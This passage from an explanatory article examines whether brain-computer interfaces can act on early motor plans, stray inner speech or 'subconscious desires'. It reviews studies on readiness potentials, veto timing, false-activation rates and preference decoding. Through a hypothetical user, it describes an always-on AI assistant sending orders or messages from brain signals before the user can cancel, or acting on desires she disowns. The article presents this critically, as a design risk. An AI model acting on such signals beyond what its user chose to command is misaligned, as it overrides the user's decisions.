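where *x* is the level of activity and Δ*x* is its change over a short time Δ*t*. The constant *I* is the weak push that comes from having agreed to move. The leak, *kx*, pulls the activity back down, and pulls harder the higher it gets. Without noise, *x* would settle just below the threshold and the person would never move. With noise, it wanders up and down until it happens to cross.

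A smooth build-up of brain activity can appear without an early decision because of how researchers average their recordings. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement. Each recording ends with activity crossing the threshold for movement, so the average rises towards it. Activity also rose and fell back at other times, but those stretches are not in the average because no movement followed. On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is also when participants said they felt the urge.

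Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and with those settings the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then tested a new prediction: if activity fluctuates all the time, people should react fastest when it is already near the threshold. They interrupted people with a click that told them to press a button at once, and the fastest responses did follow a build-up that had begun before the click. The clicks came at random, so nobody could have been preparing for them.

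Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) argue in *What is the readiness potential?* that it may therefore make little sense to compare the "onset" of the readiness potential with the time of a conscious decision. Part of the early signal in Noel's study could have a similar origin. On trials with an intention, the researchers aligned the decoder's output to the moment it crossed the threshold, so the average output would tend to rise before that moment even if the man had not yet committed himself.

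Aflalo and colleagues accept much of this account, including that a general decision to take part can set up a process that produces a movement later, at no fixed time. But they found that neural activity rose consistently on single trials, starting well before the point 150 milliseconds before movement that Schurger and colleagues propose. The activity also differed between a shrug and a squeeze, which a random drift towards moving in general would not explain. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person can have a specific plan ready while chance helps determine when they carry it out.

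Schurger's account is more worrying than Libet's for a device that acts early. If Schurger is right, the device would act on some build-ups that would otherwise have faded without any movement, whereas on Libet's account it would carry out a decision slightly ahead of time.

### How late a person can still stop

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) measured how late people can still cancel a movement that the brain has begun to prepare. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes the experiment as a "duel" between a person and a computer. Ten people wearing EEG electrodes could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point for pressing it while a light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red.

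At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers then trained it to recognise the brain activity that came before a press, so that it could try to stop the person in time. People won about two in three trials against the random signals, but about one in three against the trained computer.

The readiness potential begins more than a second before the leg muscles become active, but people rarely moved if the light turned red more than 200 milliseconds before muscle activity. After that point they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes still stop before the foot reached the button. The readiness potential therefore did not commit them to pressing it.

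When the light turned red and the person did nothing, the computer might have detected an early plan or made a mistake. To find out which, the researchers looked for a second sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms. They found it on these trials but not on trials where the stop signal had come at random. At least some of the people had therefore started to prepare a movement and then cancelled it.

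Estimates of the limit vary between studies and between people. The figure of 200 milliseconds includes the time it takes to see a red light, and an earlier study using interruptions put the limit at about 130 milliseconds. In the comparison of the clock and interruption methods, the twelve participants' limits ranged from 80 to 670 milliseconds, with an average of about 250. The limit probably also varies from one movement to the next, so a device could not reliably tell when its user had passed it.

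Suppose that a device acts half a second before the user's muscles would have moved. In the duel, people could still have cancelled for about 300 of those 500 milliseconds. Ruth, for example, might be about to select "order" when she remembers that she has resolved to stop eating late. With her own hand, she could hold back or stop halfway to the button. An assistant that acted on the first signs of the movement would already have sent the order. The Berlin group advises that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the extra speed deprives people of the chance to think again.

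A paralysed user may depend even more on the device's timing. If the user can't move any muscles, no action occurs until the decoder's output crosses its threshold, so the designers effectively decide how late the user can change their mind. They could make the device wait a few hundred milliseconds after it detects a plan and cancel the action if the plan fades, but this delay would lose much of the speed that made early detection attractive.

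### An early plan is not a hidden desire

Smith's piano often comes up in discussions of more ambitious devices that would respond to what people want, perhaps without their knowing that they want it. The Scientific American article begins with her story and then turns to predictions of such devices. Tom Oxley, the chief executive of Synchron, expects BCIs to infer these desires by combining brain data with other digital information. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, says that developers hope to reach the "subconscious precursor to thought".

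The experiments with Smith only weakly support that prediction. The early signals appeared after she had chosen to take part, and they were missing or soon faded when she had not. They indicated which movement she was about to make but did not reveal a wish she was unaware of. Synchron says it can detect a preconscious error signal just before a user selects the wrong option, but that signal also concerns an action the user has already begun to choose.

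Libet probably added to the confusion by asking people when they became aware of "wanting" to move, which sounds like a question about desire. But everyone in his study had already agreed to move and had no reason to care when. Triggiani and colleagues point out that people often have urges they intend not to act on. An experiment in which nothing is at stake can't show what brain activity looks like when a person wants something but has decided against it.

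Parietal implants can pick up more than movements. When a participant in Andersen's trial played blackjack, some neurons responded to the value of the cards, others tracked the total, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. This is evidence that an implant can record parts of a decision, but the player knew they were making it. To show that a decoder had found a hidden desire, researchers would need a signal for something the person wanted without realising it, and independent confirmation that they wanted it. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of the broader predictions because a decoder is limited by its training data. Hidden desires would be especially hard to decode, since users cannot label examples of wishes they don't know they have.

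A device that reads only motor plans can still act on a desire its user disowns. If Ruth's craving for pizza leads to a motor plan to press "order", the activity in her motor cortex may look much the same as if she had no objection to the pizza. The decoder could then place the order without any access to the craving itself, as long as it acted on the plan before she had time to stop.

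## Can a stray thought come out as a command?

A motor plan is at least the start of something a person means to do, but most thoughts are not. While Ruth works late, she might repeat a phone number to herself, rehearse an awkward conversation and silently read a menu. An always-on interface records her brain activity throughout, and its software has to pick out the few moments when she wants something done.

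Engineers had trouble telling commands from unintended signals in eye movements long before they could decode speech from the brain. Robert Jacob of the US Naval Research Laboratory built computer displays that people controlled by looking at them. The simplest design would let the user's gaze replace the mouse. Jacob (1991) wrote in *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* that this feels empowering at first, but soon "everywhere you look, another command is activated". He called it the Midas Touch problem, after the mythical king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Ideally, the computer would respond only to looks the user meant as commands, but Jacob considered these "impossible to distinguish in general" from ordinary looking around.

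His software could work out what people were looking at, but not why. It ignored the eye's small jitters and reported a gaze only after the eye had stayed within about half a degree for 100 milliseconds. One common remedy is to make a button respond only to a long stare. *EEG Negativity in Fixations Used for Gaze-Based Control* notes that a threshold of a second or more makes false commands rare but also makes control slow and tiring. *Magilock*, a more recent study of eye control, still lists the Midas touch as one of the main problems.

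This problem is worse for thought than for gaze, because people can look away from a screen but can't stop thinking for an hour to avoid giving commands. How long a thought lasts is also a poor test of whether it is a command, because people often dwell longer on a worry than on an instruction. Many people think partly in inner speech, which helps them remember lists, plan and read. If inner speech activates the brain areas that a speech decoder records from, the decoder could pick up words all day that the user never meant to send.

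For a long time, the evidence that a stray thought could come out as a command was weak. *Decoding Inner Speech Using Electrocorticography* (Martin, Iturrate and colleagues, 2018) reviewed recordings from the surface of the brain. One of the few results for whole words came from software that tried to tell which of two words a person was silently repeating. In the review's example, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

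### Inner speech in the motor cortex

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger signal from electrodes inside the motor cortex. The Stanford-led team worked with four people who could not speak intelligibly because of ALS or a stroke. One was the man from the home-use study, and another could move only his eyes. The participants tried to say seven short words aloud, mouthed them, listened to them, read them silently, and said them in their minds in three ways, such as by imagining the mouth movements or the sound of a voice.

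For one woman with ALS, the decoder identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she said only in her mind. For another woman, who had had a stroke, it did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%). Guessing would identify one word in seven, or 14.3%.

Kunz and colleagues found that the brain uses closely related patterns for inner speech and attempted speech, so a decoder built for attempted speech may also pick up inner speech. The seven words tested differed from one another in nearly the same ways in both, but the differences were smaller in inner speech. Inner speech may produce activity too weak to move the muscles. When the researchers trained a decoder only on attempted speech and tried it on silently spoken sentences, it did better than chance for all three participants.

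The two kinds of speech also differed in a way that a decoder could use. To measure this, the researchers mixed attempted and inner speech at random within the same session, because electrode signals drift over time and could otherwise have created a false difference. They then averaged the activity for all seven words in each condition and drew a line between the two averages:

**v** = (**c**<sub>attempted</sub> − **c**<sub>inner</sub>) / ‖**c**<sub>attempted</sub> − **c**<sub>inner</sub>‖

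Here **c** is the average activity in one condition, and dividing by the length of the difference leaves only its direction. The researchers call this direction the "motor-intent" dimension. The activity's position along it helps show whether the person is trying to speak, regardless of the word. When they removed this dimension from the data, a decoder still identified the words about as well, but it more often confused attempted speech with inner speech. The dimension was present even in the man who could move only his eyes, whose attempts to speak produced no visible movement.

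The motor-intent dimension separates trying to speak from thinking in words. Despite its name, it doesn't reveal an intention in the sense of a settled plan. Ruth is trying to speak whether she says "one margherita, please" to a waiter or to her assistant.

### What the decoder picked up without being told

Inner speech could also be useful for giving commands, since trying to speak is tiring for people with paralysis. Kunz and colleagues built a decoder that worked in real time while people silently said sentences they had been shown. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of words wrong, depending on the person. Two participants also used the full vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. One was the man from the home-use study, who imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out. Card and colleagues measured an error rate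 below 1% when he tried to speak.

These sentences were deliberate, so the researchers also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. They showed the woman with ALS three arrows, hid them, and had her move a joystick in the same directions, without telling her how to remember the order. Before she moved, activity in a speech area contained information about all three directions, probably because she was saying something like "up, right, up" to herself. They detected no such signal there with a single arrow, which takes little effort to remember, or with a drawn shape that required similar hand movements. The signal was stronger when they asked her to memorise arrows in words rather than as a picture.

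Two participants then looked at a grid of a hundred coloured shapes and counted the ones that matched a description. When limited to number words, the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. Its language model treated each number separately, so the rising order could not have come from the model. With the ordinary 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 numbers per trial for one participant and 2 for the other, although the grids contained 10 to 20 matching shapes.

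In the most open-ended test, people thought about things like a favourite film quotation or their morning routine, or tried to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when the prompt called for verbal thought than when people tried to clear their minds. The output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and Kunz and colleagues didn't publish it because they couldn't tell whether it matched what people had been thinking.

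This helps protect privacy but does less to prevent false activations, because a device can act on the wrong words as easily as on the right ones. If Ruth's assistant responds to any text it receives, a garbled piece of a daydream could still activate it.

### Training the decoder to stay silent

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. One is for devices that respond to attempted speech. The usual training data pair attempts to speak with the sounds the person was trying to make. The researchers added recordings of inner speech and labelled them all as silence, so that the decoder would learn to produce nothing from similar activity. On recorded data, the new decoder handled attempted speech as well as the old one and produced far less output during inner speech. They have not yet tested it on someone using the device live.

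Even without this training, leaks may be uncommon. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the home-use participant's implant "rarely falsely detected that he wanted to speak" during conversation. The training would matter most for people whose inner speech produces a strong signal.

The method would miss stray thoughts that become attempts to speak. Ruth might mutter at her screen, start a reply and think better of it, or talk to someone else. Speech can also disrupt a different kind of command. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that attempts to speak interfered with a cursor that a man with ALS controlled from the same part of his brain, so he alternated between speech and the cursor.

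The decoder might also miss inner speech that differs from its training examples, which were short sentences people said silently on cue. Spontaneous thoughts may be fainter and more broken up, which could make them easier to ignore, but the test didn't include any. The method also can't protect a device that takes its commands from inner speech, because it would block the commands too.

### A silent password

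For those devices, the researchers tried a keyword. The decoder runs all the time, but the software blocks its output until it detects the silently spoken word "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because it has a complex sound and people rarely say it. The woman with ALS silently said 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. The system correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%).

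The test was small, so even if the system had stayed locked in all 40 trials without the keyword, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as about 7%. The language model was also set up as if the keyword would occur in half of the trials, which matched the test but would be far too often for everyday life. Assuming a lower rate should reduce false unlocking, though the system might then miss the keyword more often.

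A keyword only blocks thoughts that come before it. Suppose Ruth unlocks the device to dictate a message to her manager and thinks "what an idiot" halfway through. She said those words as silently as the rest of the message, so nothing obvious would make the decoder leave them out. Intrusive thoughts, which arrive against a person's will, could end up in the message the same way. She could also unlock the device by accident if the film's title song was stuck in her head. Asking her to confirm the finished message would catch some of these mistakes.

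Auto-send, as Bashkansky imagines it, uses neither safeguard. Her confusion about a plot isn't an attempt to speak, and she doesn't think of a keyword before each request.

### Why a 99% accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Even a very accurate detector can cause more false activations than real ones, because people give commands during only a tiny part of the day. Suppose Ruth's headset checks her brain activity once a second, and she gives ten commands an hour, each lasting a second. The detector catches 95% of her commands and wrongly fires in 1% of the seconds when she isn't giving one. In an hour, this produces

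- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real activations
- 3,590 × 0.01 ≈ 36 false activations

Ruth meant only 9.5 of about 45 actions, or roughly one in five. Yet the detector gave the right answer in 99% of the seconds. The general formula is

share of actions meant = *sn* / [*sn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)]

where *N* is the number of checks an hour, *n* the number of real commands, *s* the share of commands the detector catches and *f* the share of idle checks in which it wrongly fires. The result depends heavily on how often the person uses the device:

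| Real commands an hour | Caught | False activations | Share of actions meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 36 | 3% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 36 | 21% |
| 100 | 95 | 35 | 73% |
| 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% |

Someone who types by brain signal for an hour might hardly notice this detector's mistakes, but an assistant that waits in the background for an occasional request would be unusable with it. Even if the detector caught every command, the share of actions that Ruth meant would rise only from 21% to 22%. For nine in ten actions to be intended, the detector would have to misfire in only about one idle second in 3,400.

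The designers could require the detector to fire two seconds in a row, and Ruth would hold each command for that long. If the mistakes were independent, false activations would drop to about one every three hours, and the detector would still catch about 90% of her commands. But they probably aren't, since a conversation or a daydream can produce similar brain activity for minutes.

### False activations in recordings

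The 1% in the example is realistic for a simple decoder. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) used brain recordings from five epilepsy patients who could speak normally to train decoders to recognise seven syllables the patients said aloud or mouthed. During rest between the syllables, the decoders wrongly detected one in 0.7% of segments for spoken syllables and 1.4% for mouthed ones. Each segment lasted 0.7 seconds, so the lower rate would produce about 37 false activations in an hour of rest.

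The problem was worse when the patients watched and heard someone else say the syllables. The decoder for spoken syllables misfired on 37% of segments, and the decoder for mouthed syllables misfired on 28%. Changes in the signal between recordings caused part of this, since the decoders also misfired on about a quarter of the rest segments in the listening task. After the researchers adjusted for those changes, the rates while listening fell to 21% and 16%, compared with 7.5% and 6% at rest. Results varied widely from one patient to another, and isolated syllables are probably easier to confuse than whole words.

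A speech decoder can learn to ignore listening. *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* (Silva, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for two people who were unable to speak after strokes. One model detected possible attempts to speak, another examined about four seconds of brain activity to rule out reading and listening, and a third chose among ten words. The system had no false activations during 63 minutes of reading and listening, some of it between attempts to speak, or during six minutes in which one participant recalled personal memories. Its one false activation came from a laugh. When the researchers reran the recordings without the protection against reading and listening, false activations came as often as every 27 seconds for one participant and every three minutes for the other.

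That is the best evidence that designers can prevent many false activations, but an hour is a short test. Seeing none in 63 minutes is compatible with a true rate of nearly three an hour, and seeing none in six minutes is compatible with as many as thirty an hour. The test of recalled memories is the closest to ordinary thinking, so the evidence is weakest for the conditions in which an always-on assistant would usually operate.

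Clicks are simpler to decode than words. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface*, Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024) followed a man with ALS who selected letters by trying to close his hand. The software classified his brain activity ten times a second. At first it clicked only when seven classifications in a row indicated a grasp. This caught 94.9% of his attempts and produced 1.74 false clicks an hour. He found it too insensitive, so the researchers lowered the requirement to any four of the last seven, which caught 97.8% but produced about six false clicks an hour.

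He was making almost 700 correct clicks an hour, so even with the more sensitive setting, he meant over 99% of all detected clicks. If he had given only ten commands an hour and the detector had misfired as many times an hour, he would have meant about 62%. The actual figure for such light use could be higher or lower, because the researchers measured false clicks while he was busy spelling.

In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) took a click decoder that worked well for a woman during the day and applied it to 86 hours of recordings from nights when she wasn't using the device. It would have produced 245 false clicks an hour. A separate command, which required more than 7.6 seconds of sustained activity, would still have gone off 13 times an hour.

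A woman on a ventilator needed to call a caregiver at night, so researchers chose a signal that her brain was unlikely to produce by chance. To call, she tried to move her hand for one four-second cycle of her ventilator, rested for the next, and repeated this about eleven times, which took around a minute and a half. Over 337 nights, false calls occurred on 8% of nights and missed calls on 15%. When the researchers shortened the sequence to ten repetitions to reduce missed calls, there were two false calls the next night, and she asked to go back to eleven.

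The man could delete a wrong letter, so he accepted more false clicks in return for faster spelling. But a false call at night woke both the woman and her caregiver, so she preferred to risk the device missing a real one. Designers of an always-on assistant don't yet have the measurements to choose between false and missed commands. Leinders and colleagues could not calculate the woman's daytime false-click rate, because nobody had recorded which clicks she meant.

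## Can a machine read a desire the user never expressed, and has one acted on it?

Unlike click decoders, which look for commands, some systems use implicit input to estimate what a person would like and then act on the estimate. Auto-send would similarly relabel a plot because Bashkansky felt confused by it. Researchers have built several such systems since 2016, and some press reports described them as reading subconscious wishes. In most of them, people were reacting to something on a screen, and such a reaction may come from a desire, but also from a judgement, surprise or simple attention.

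### A cursor steered by people's reactions

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) steered a cursor with the brain activity of people who did not know they were influencing it. About every three seconds, the cursor jumped to a neighbouring point on a 16-point grid, which had one corner marked as the target. It moved at random for the first 600 jumps, while 64 scalp electrodes recorded each participant's responses. Software learned to distinguish responses to jumps straight towards the target from responses to jumps at least 135 degrees off course.

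For 16 of the 19 participants, the researchers then let the software influence the cursor. After each jump, it classified the person's brain response as "correct" or "incorrect" and made the cursor more likely to repeat the directions it had classified as correct. The cursor now needed a median of 13 jumps to reach the target, compared with 27 when it moved at random. A simulated cursor with perfect feedback needed 10. The brain signals therefore closed most of the gap between random movement and perfect feedback:

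(27 − 13) / (27 − 10) ≈ 82%

On a larger grid of 36 points, which the software had not been trained on, the median fell from 90 jumps to 23, compared with 14 with perfect feedback.

Thorsten Zander said in innovations report's *Brain-Computer Interface* that the system could detect "unconscious brain signals" and turn them into instructions. The participants didn't know they were influencing the cursor, but they knew where it was supposed to go. The researchers had told them to judge whether each jump was acceptable and to record their answer with a key press, which the software logged but didn't use to steer. The system was therefore detecting a judgement that people were making deliberately. The experiment doesn't show whether the signal would be as clear in someone who was only half watching.

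The signal came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, and changed gradually with how far a jump strayed from the right direction. Zander and colleagues think the participants expected each jump to go towards the target, and the signal reflected how well the jump matched this expectation. They treat expectation as closely related to intention, which is reasonable when everyone knows which corner is the target.

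In daily life, people can expect something without wanting it. Ruth may expect her assistant to suggest pizza at ten o'clock, because it does so every night, and wish it would stop. An assistant that learned from this kind of signal might treat her lack of surprise as approval.

Zander and colleagues also imagine an electronic book that changes its plot to suit the reader's emotional reactions, without the reader needing to know that the system exists. They warn that using automatic responses this way could undermine informed consent, and say users should always have full information about what such a system is doing and why.

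### Relevant words and matching links

Similar signals can help choose what a person reads next. Eugster, Ruotsalo and colleagues tested this in *Natural brain-information interfaces* (2016) with 15 people wearing EEG caps. Each person chose one of two topics, such as atoms or money, and then read the openings of the Wikipedia articles on both, in alternating sentences. The software estimated from the EEG which words were relevant to the chosen topic and used those words to search about four million articles.

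The system recognised relevant words better than chance for 13 of the 15 people. For 10 of them, it also found significantly more relevant articles than with randomised signals. In one session, it ranked the words "matter" and "atomic" highest, and its top ten recommendations were closely related to atoms.

Much of the search's performance came from the text itself. The search gave each word a weight that rises with how often the word occurs in an article and falls with how common it is in the whole collection. "Nucleus" has a high weight and "the" has a very low one, so a wrong guess about whether "the" was relevant had little effect. The median weight was 5.00 for relevant words and 1.46 for irrelevant ones, and these weights explained more of the difference between the two groups than the predictions from the EEG did.

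The participants had picked the topic themselves, so the software was detecting relevance to a goal they already had in mind. Relevance is also different from desire. Someone reading about a medicine's side effects will find the word "nausea" relevant, and Ruth might respond strongly to "pizza" in an article about how to stop eating at night. Leiva, Traver and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* that people may attend to something only because it stands out or outrages them.

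A more recent system tried to show people useful links without being asked. Robert Jacob, who described the Midas Touch problem in 1991, helped design it. Russell, Hincks and colleagues (2025) want to build a memory aid that brings up bookmarks a person saved while in a similar brain state. Their prototype, described in *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood oxygen with light. Eight people wore a sensor over the left eyebrow while they furnished imaginary rooms, sometimes looking at pictures for ideas and sometimes choosing furniture on a $750 budget. About every 17 seconds, the software guessed which task they were doing and displayed the matching links.

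The model was right for 132 of 224 guesses, or 59%, compared with about half by chance. Its results were nearly perfect for one person and worse than chance for several others. Russell and colleagues concluded that it was not good enough for live use, which they blamed mainly on a lack of training data. In a later analysis, with models trained on the other participants' recordings and longer stretches of data, the best model was right 71% of the time. Even a perfect version would only distinguish browsing for ideas from shopping under pressure, without detecting which sofa someone wanted.

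### Attractive faces

Attraction is closer to desire than relevance is. In 2021 Michiel Spapé and colleagues showed 30 volunteers hundreds of computer-generated portraits and recorded their EEG responses. They used these responses to generate new faces that each volunteer should find attractive. The volunteers then judged the new faces alongside comparison images in a double-blind test. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, the new faces matched people's preferences with over 80% accuracy.

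Tech Monitor wrote that the software learned to recognise "subconscious signs of attraction". But the researchers had asked volunteers to pay attention to the faces they found attractive, so they were consciously picking them out. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, describe a similar experiment in which people made a mental note of each attractive face and later clicked on their choices. They explain that the brain responds more strongly to uncommon, relevant items that a person is attending to, and more strongly still when the person mentally counts them. Part of the signal may therefore have come from volunteers recognising a face they were looking for. The Helsinki group had already used brain signals to control simpler features of generated faces, such as hair colour.

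The system still captured something the volunteers might not have been able to describe, because people usually know whether they like a face but often can't say which features make it attractive. The software learned each person's taste from their reactions to individual faces. It therefore used a preference that nobody had put into words, although the volunteers were aware of each reaction. Finding a face attractive also doesn't mean wanting to meet the person.

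### A preference the participants did not report

Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2023), in *Contradicted by the Brain*, looked for preferences that people had not reported. Their 31 participants watched 240 generated faces flash several times at two a second, and selected the ones they had found attractive. The researchers then took only the faces that a participant had never selected, and compared brain responses to those that the group as a whole ranked in its top third with responses to those in its bottom third.

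Software could distinguish popular faces from unpopular ones better than chance for 13 of the 25 participants with suitable data. The average score across all 25 was 0.60, which means the software would rank a popular face above an unpopular one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Davis and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Some people may have found a face attractive but left it out because it was "not my type", which would be close to a disowned desire. They may also have recognised that other people would like a face. Other explanations are less interesting. A face that someone almost selected could produce a stronger response than one they disliked, and leaving it out doesn't mean denying any attraction. Popular faces may also look different from unpopular ones. The faces the software rated low tended to look older, so some of the signal could have been a response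 to apparent age.

Another result makes a hidden attraction less likely. Faces that participants went on to select produced a stronger response both at the front of the head and further back, while popular faces they had passed over produced a stronger response only further back. If participants were attracted to those popular faces without admitting it, their brain activity still differed somewhat from when they did admit it.

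Brain activity seems to reflect popular taste in other settings as well. The researcher Alexander Genevsky told PsyPost that brain activity linked to emotional reactions can predict what large groups will choose, even when their backgrounds differ from those of the people scanned. That could help a company forecast sales, but the same activity may be a poor guide to what one person wants.

### One brain pattern can accompany several mental states

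Suppose that researchers find a region that becomes active whenever people crave food. It is tempting to conclude that Ruth craves food whenever that region is active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this step reverse inference. It can provide some evidence but is "not deductively valid", because other mental states may activate the same region. The strength of the evidence depends on how selective the region is, and Bayes' rule shows why:

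*P*(*D* | *A*) = *P*(*A* | *D*)*P*(*D*) / [*P*(*A* | *D*)*P*(*D*) + *P*(*A* | not *D*)*P*(not *D*)]

Here *D* is the desire, *A* is the activity, and *P*(*D* | *A*) is the probability of the desire given the activity. Suppose Ruth craves food for 10% of the evening, and the region is active during 80% of that time and 30% of the rest. The probability that she craves food when the region is active is then

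0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 23%

If the region were active during only 5% of the time without a craving, the figure would rise to 64%.

A single brain region often responds to many different things. The ventral striatum, a deep brain structure often associated with reward, responds to food, money, social situations, humour and unexpected outcomes, according to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026). The amygdala responds to frightening faces, but *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* notes that learning, surprise and attention activate it too.

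The same problem arises when a machine tries to recognise a disowned desire from signs of inner conflict. The anterior cingulate cortex is heavily involved in processing conflicting information, but *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that it also responds to gaining and losing rewards. Activity there could mean that Ruth is struggling with her resolution, or only that she has missed a discount.

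A better sensor would not solve this problem on its own, because the other mental states may produce the same activity. Decoders that use a whole pattern of activity can be more selective than those that use a single region, and researchers can test how well they predict. But the experiments made the task easier by limiting what participants could respond to. Zander's participants had only the cursor to react to, and Eugster's readers had only two topics. During Ruth's evening, an advert, a typo or an email from her manager could trigger a similar response.

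### Wanting something without liking it

Even a signal that reliably indicated reward could mean two different things. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. When researchers removed almost all the dopamine from rats' reward systems, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still made their usual facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat more without making them seem to enjoy the food more. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson use the distinction to explain why people with an addiction can crave a drug intensely even when it gives them little pleasure.

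A decoder could therefore detect one and miss the other. The judgements in the face experiment were probably closer to liking, since the volunteers had nothing to pursue. Many emotion decoders also estimate how pleasant an experience is, and they don't yet do it well. In an fNIRS experiment that Leiva and colleagues describe, software using one person's brain activity was less than 60% accurate at predicting whether a picture was pleasant. Combining the signals of five people raised accuracy to as much as 65%.

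If Ruth's headset detected that she enjoyed looking at a photograph of a pizza, that would not show that she wanted to eat one. The headset could also detect a strong craving for a pizza that she would hardly enjoy.

### Who can label a subconscious desire?

Someone has to supply the correct answer, or label, for each example a decoder learns from. In the experiments, the labels came from what people knew, reported or did.

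| Study | What the software learned to distinguish | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Zander and colleagues | Jumps towards the target and jumps away from it | The target's position, which participants could see |
| Eugster and colleagues | Relevant and irrelevant words | Participants' own judgements of the words |
| Russell and colleagues | Looking for ideas and choosing furniture | The task the researchers had assigned |
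| Davis and colleagues, selected faces | How attractive a person found a face | How often that person selected it |
| Davis and colleagues, unselected faces | Popular and unpopular faces | The group's selections |

The labels in the last row came from the group's choices, so the software learned to recognise popularity. It may also have found a hidden attraction in some people, but the labels could not confirm that. In every other row, the labels depended on what the participant knew or reported.

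Asking people to imagine what they want doesn't avoid the problem. In *Product semantics translation from brain activity via adversarial learning* (2021), volunteers followed instructions such as "Imagine a high heel you like" while software used their EEG to alter a picture of a shoe. The instruction made the preference conscious and told the researchers what the person was thinking about.

A company could try training a decoder on conscious desires and then applying it when the user reports none. Ruth might label a few hundred moments when she knew she was hungry, and the software would look for the same pattern at other times. This would work only if a subconscious desire produced much the same brain activity as a conscious one. The difference between selected and unselected faces is only weak evidence against that, because nobody knows whether the unselected faces involved a desire.

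The software could get its labels from Ruth's behaviour instead of asking her. If she keeps returning to photographs of restaurants and orders food an hour later, it could learn from the brain activity that came before the order. This is probably the most practical way to detect a desire she isn't aware of. But people also click on things by mistake or out of curiosity, and an order doesn't show whether she was unaware of her hunger earlier or just didn't mention it. The software would also need to predict her orders better with the brain data than with her browsing history alone, since recommendation systems already use browsing history to make such predictions.

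### Oxley's forecast and Shanechi's reply

Tom Oxley, the head of Synchron, expects combining the two kinds of data to work. According to Scientific American, he predicts that BCIs could then respond to what a person wants in ways that nudge their thinking and behaviour. The reporter describes these wants as "potentially subconscious ones", but does not quote Oxley using that phrase.

Oxley's main evidence comes from Synchron's work with the chip company NVIDIA on foundation models, which are large AI models that learn general patterns from a lot of data. He says they are finding unexpected signals in motor cortex recordings that had looked like noise. If he is right, an implant designed to detect clicks may already record more about its user than its designers intended.

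Maryam Shanechi doubts these predictions because a decoder is limited by its training data. She says that "it's not magic" and that such data are hard to obtain. Nevertheless, she is building foundation models herself, from thousands of hours of recordings of many people's brains. She wants to track symptoms of psychiatric conditions so that doctors can adjust brain stimulation to each patient, but she doesn't yet know whether the relevant signals appear across much of the brain or only in particular areas.

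Larger models may find patterns nobody was looking for, as Oxley says, but researchers would still have to work out what those patterns mean, and Shanechi's objection applies to that step. Researchers can compare a signal with the symptoms a patient describes. If a user can't report a wish, they have nothing to compare the signal with unless the user's behaviour reveals it. Synchron's own example, the error signal before a wrong selection, is much easier to label than a hidden desire because the mistake becomes obvious a moment later.

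Other recent work is much more modest than Oxley's forecast. *MindAU* (2026) notes that studies that use brain signals as implicit guidance for image editing still rely mainly on responses to something the person is shown. *EEGFaceSem* (2026), a set of EEG recordings for testing models that link brain activity to images, groups its faces by visible features such as age and smiling.

### How close any system has come

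"Reading subconscious desires" doesn't accurately describe any of these systems. Zander's cursor acted on brain activity without its users' knowledge, but they could see the target it was moving towards and were consciously judging its movements against that target. The 2023 face study found signs of a preference that people had not reported, but it only analysed recordings. Nobody in these experiments had to say whether they wanted a machine to act on their reaction, so the results can't show whether software could tell desires people endorse from ones they reject.

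An assistant could still act on an unwanted desire without reading anything hidden. It could show Ruth a series of dishes, as Zander's system showed people a series of jumps, and note which dish produced the strongest response. If it then ordered that dish, it might have mistaken surprise at the price for hunger. Or it might have correctly detected a craving that she was aware of and had decided to ignore.

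## What happens when an AI model fills in the rest of a thought?

A noisy brain signal often fits several requests, so most decoders combine it with a prior, usually from a language model. The prior can also draw on the user's past requests, the time of day or the document on the screen. This makes decoding more accurate on average, but the system can also output a request when the brain signal is evidence against it.

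### When the prior outweighs the signal

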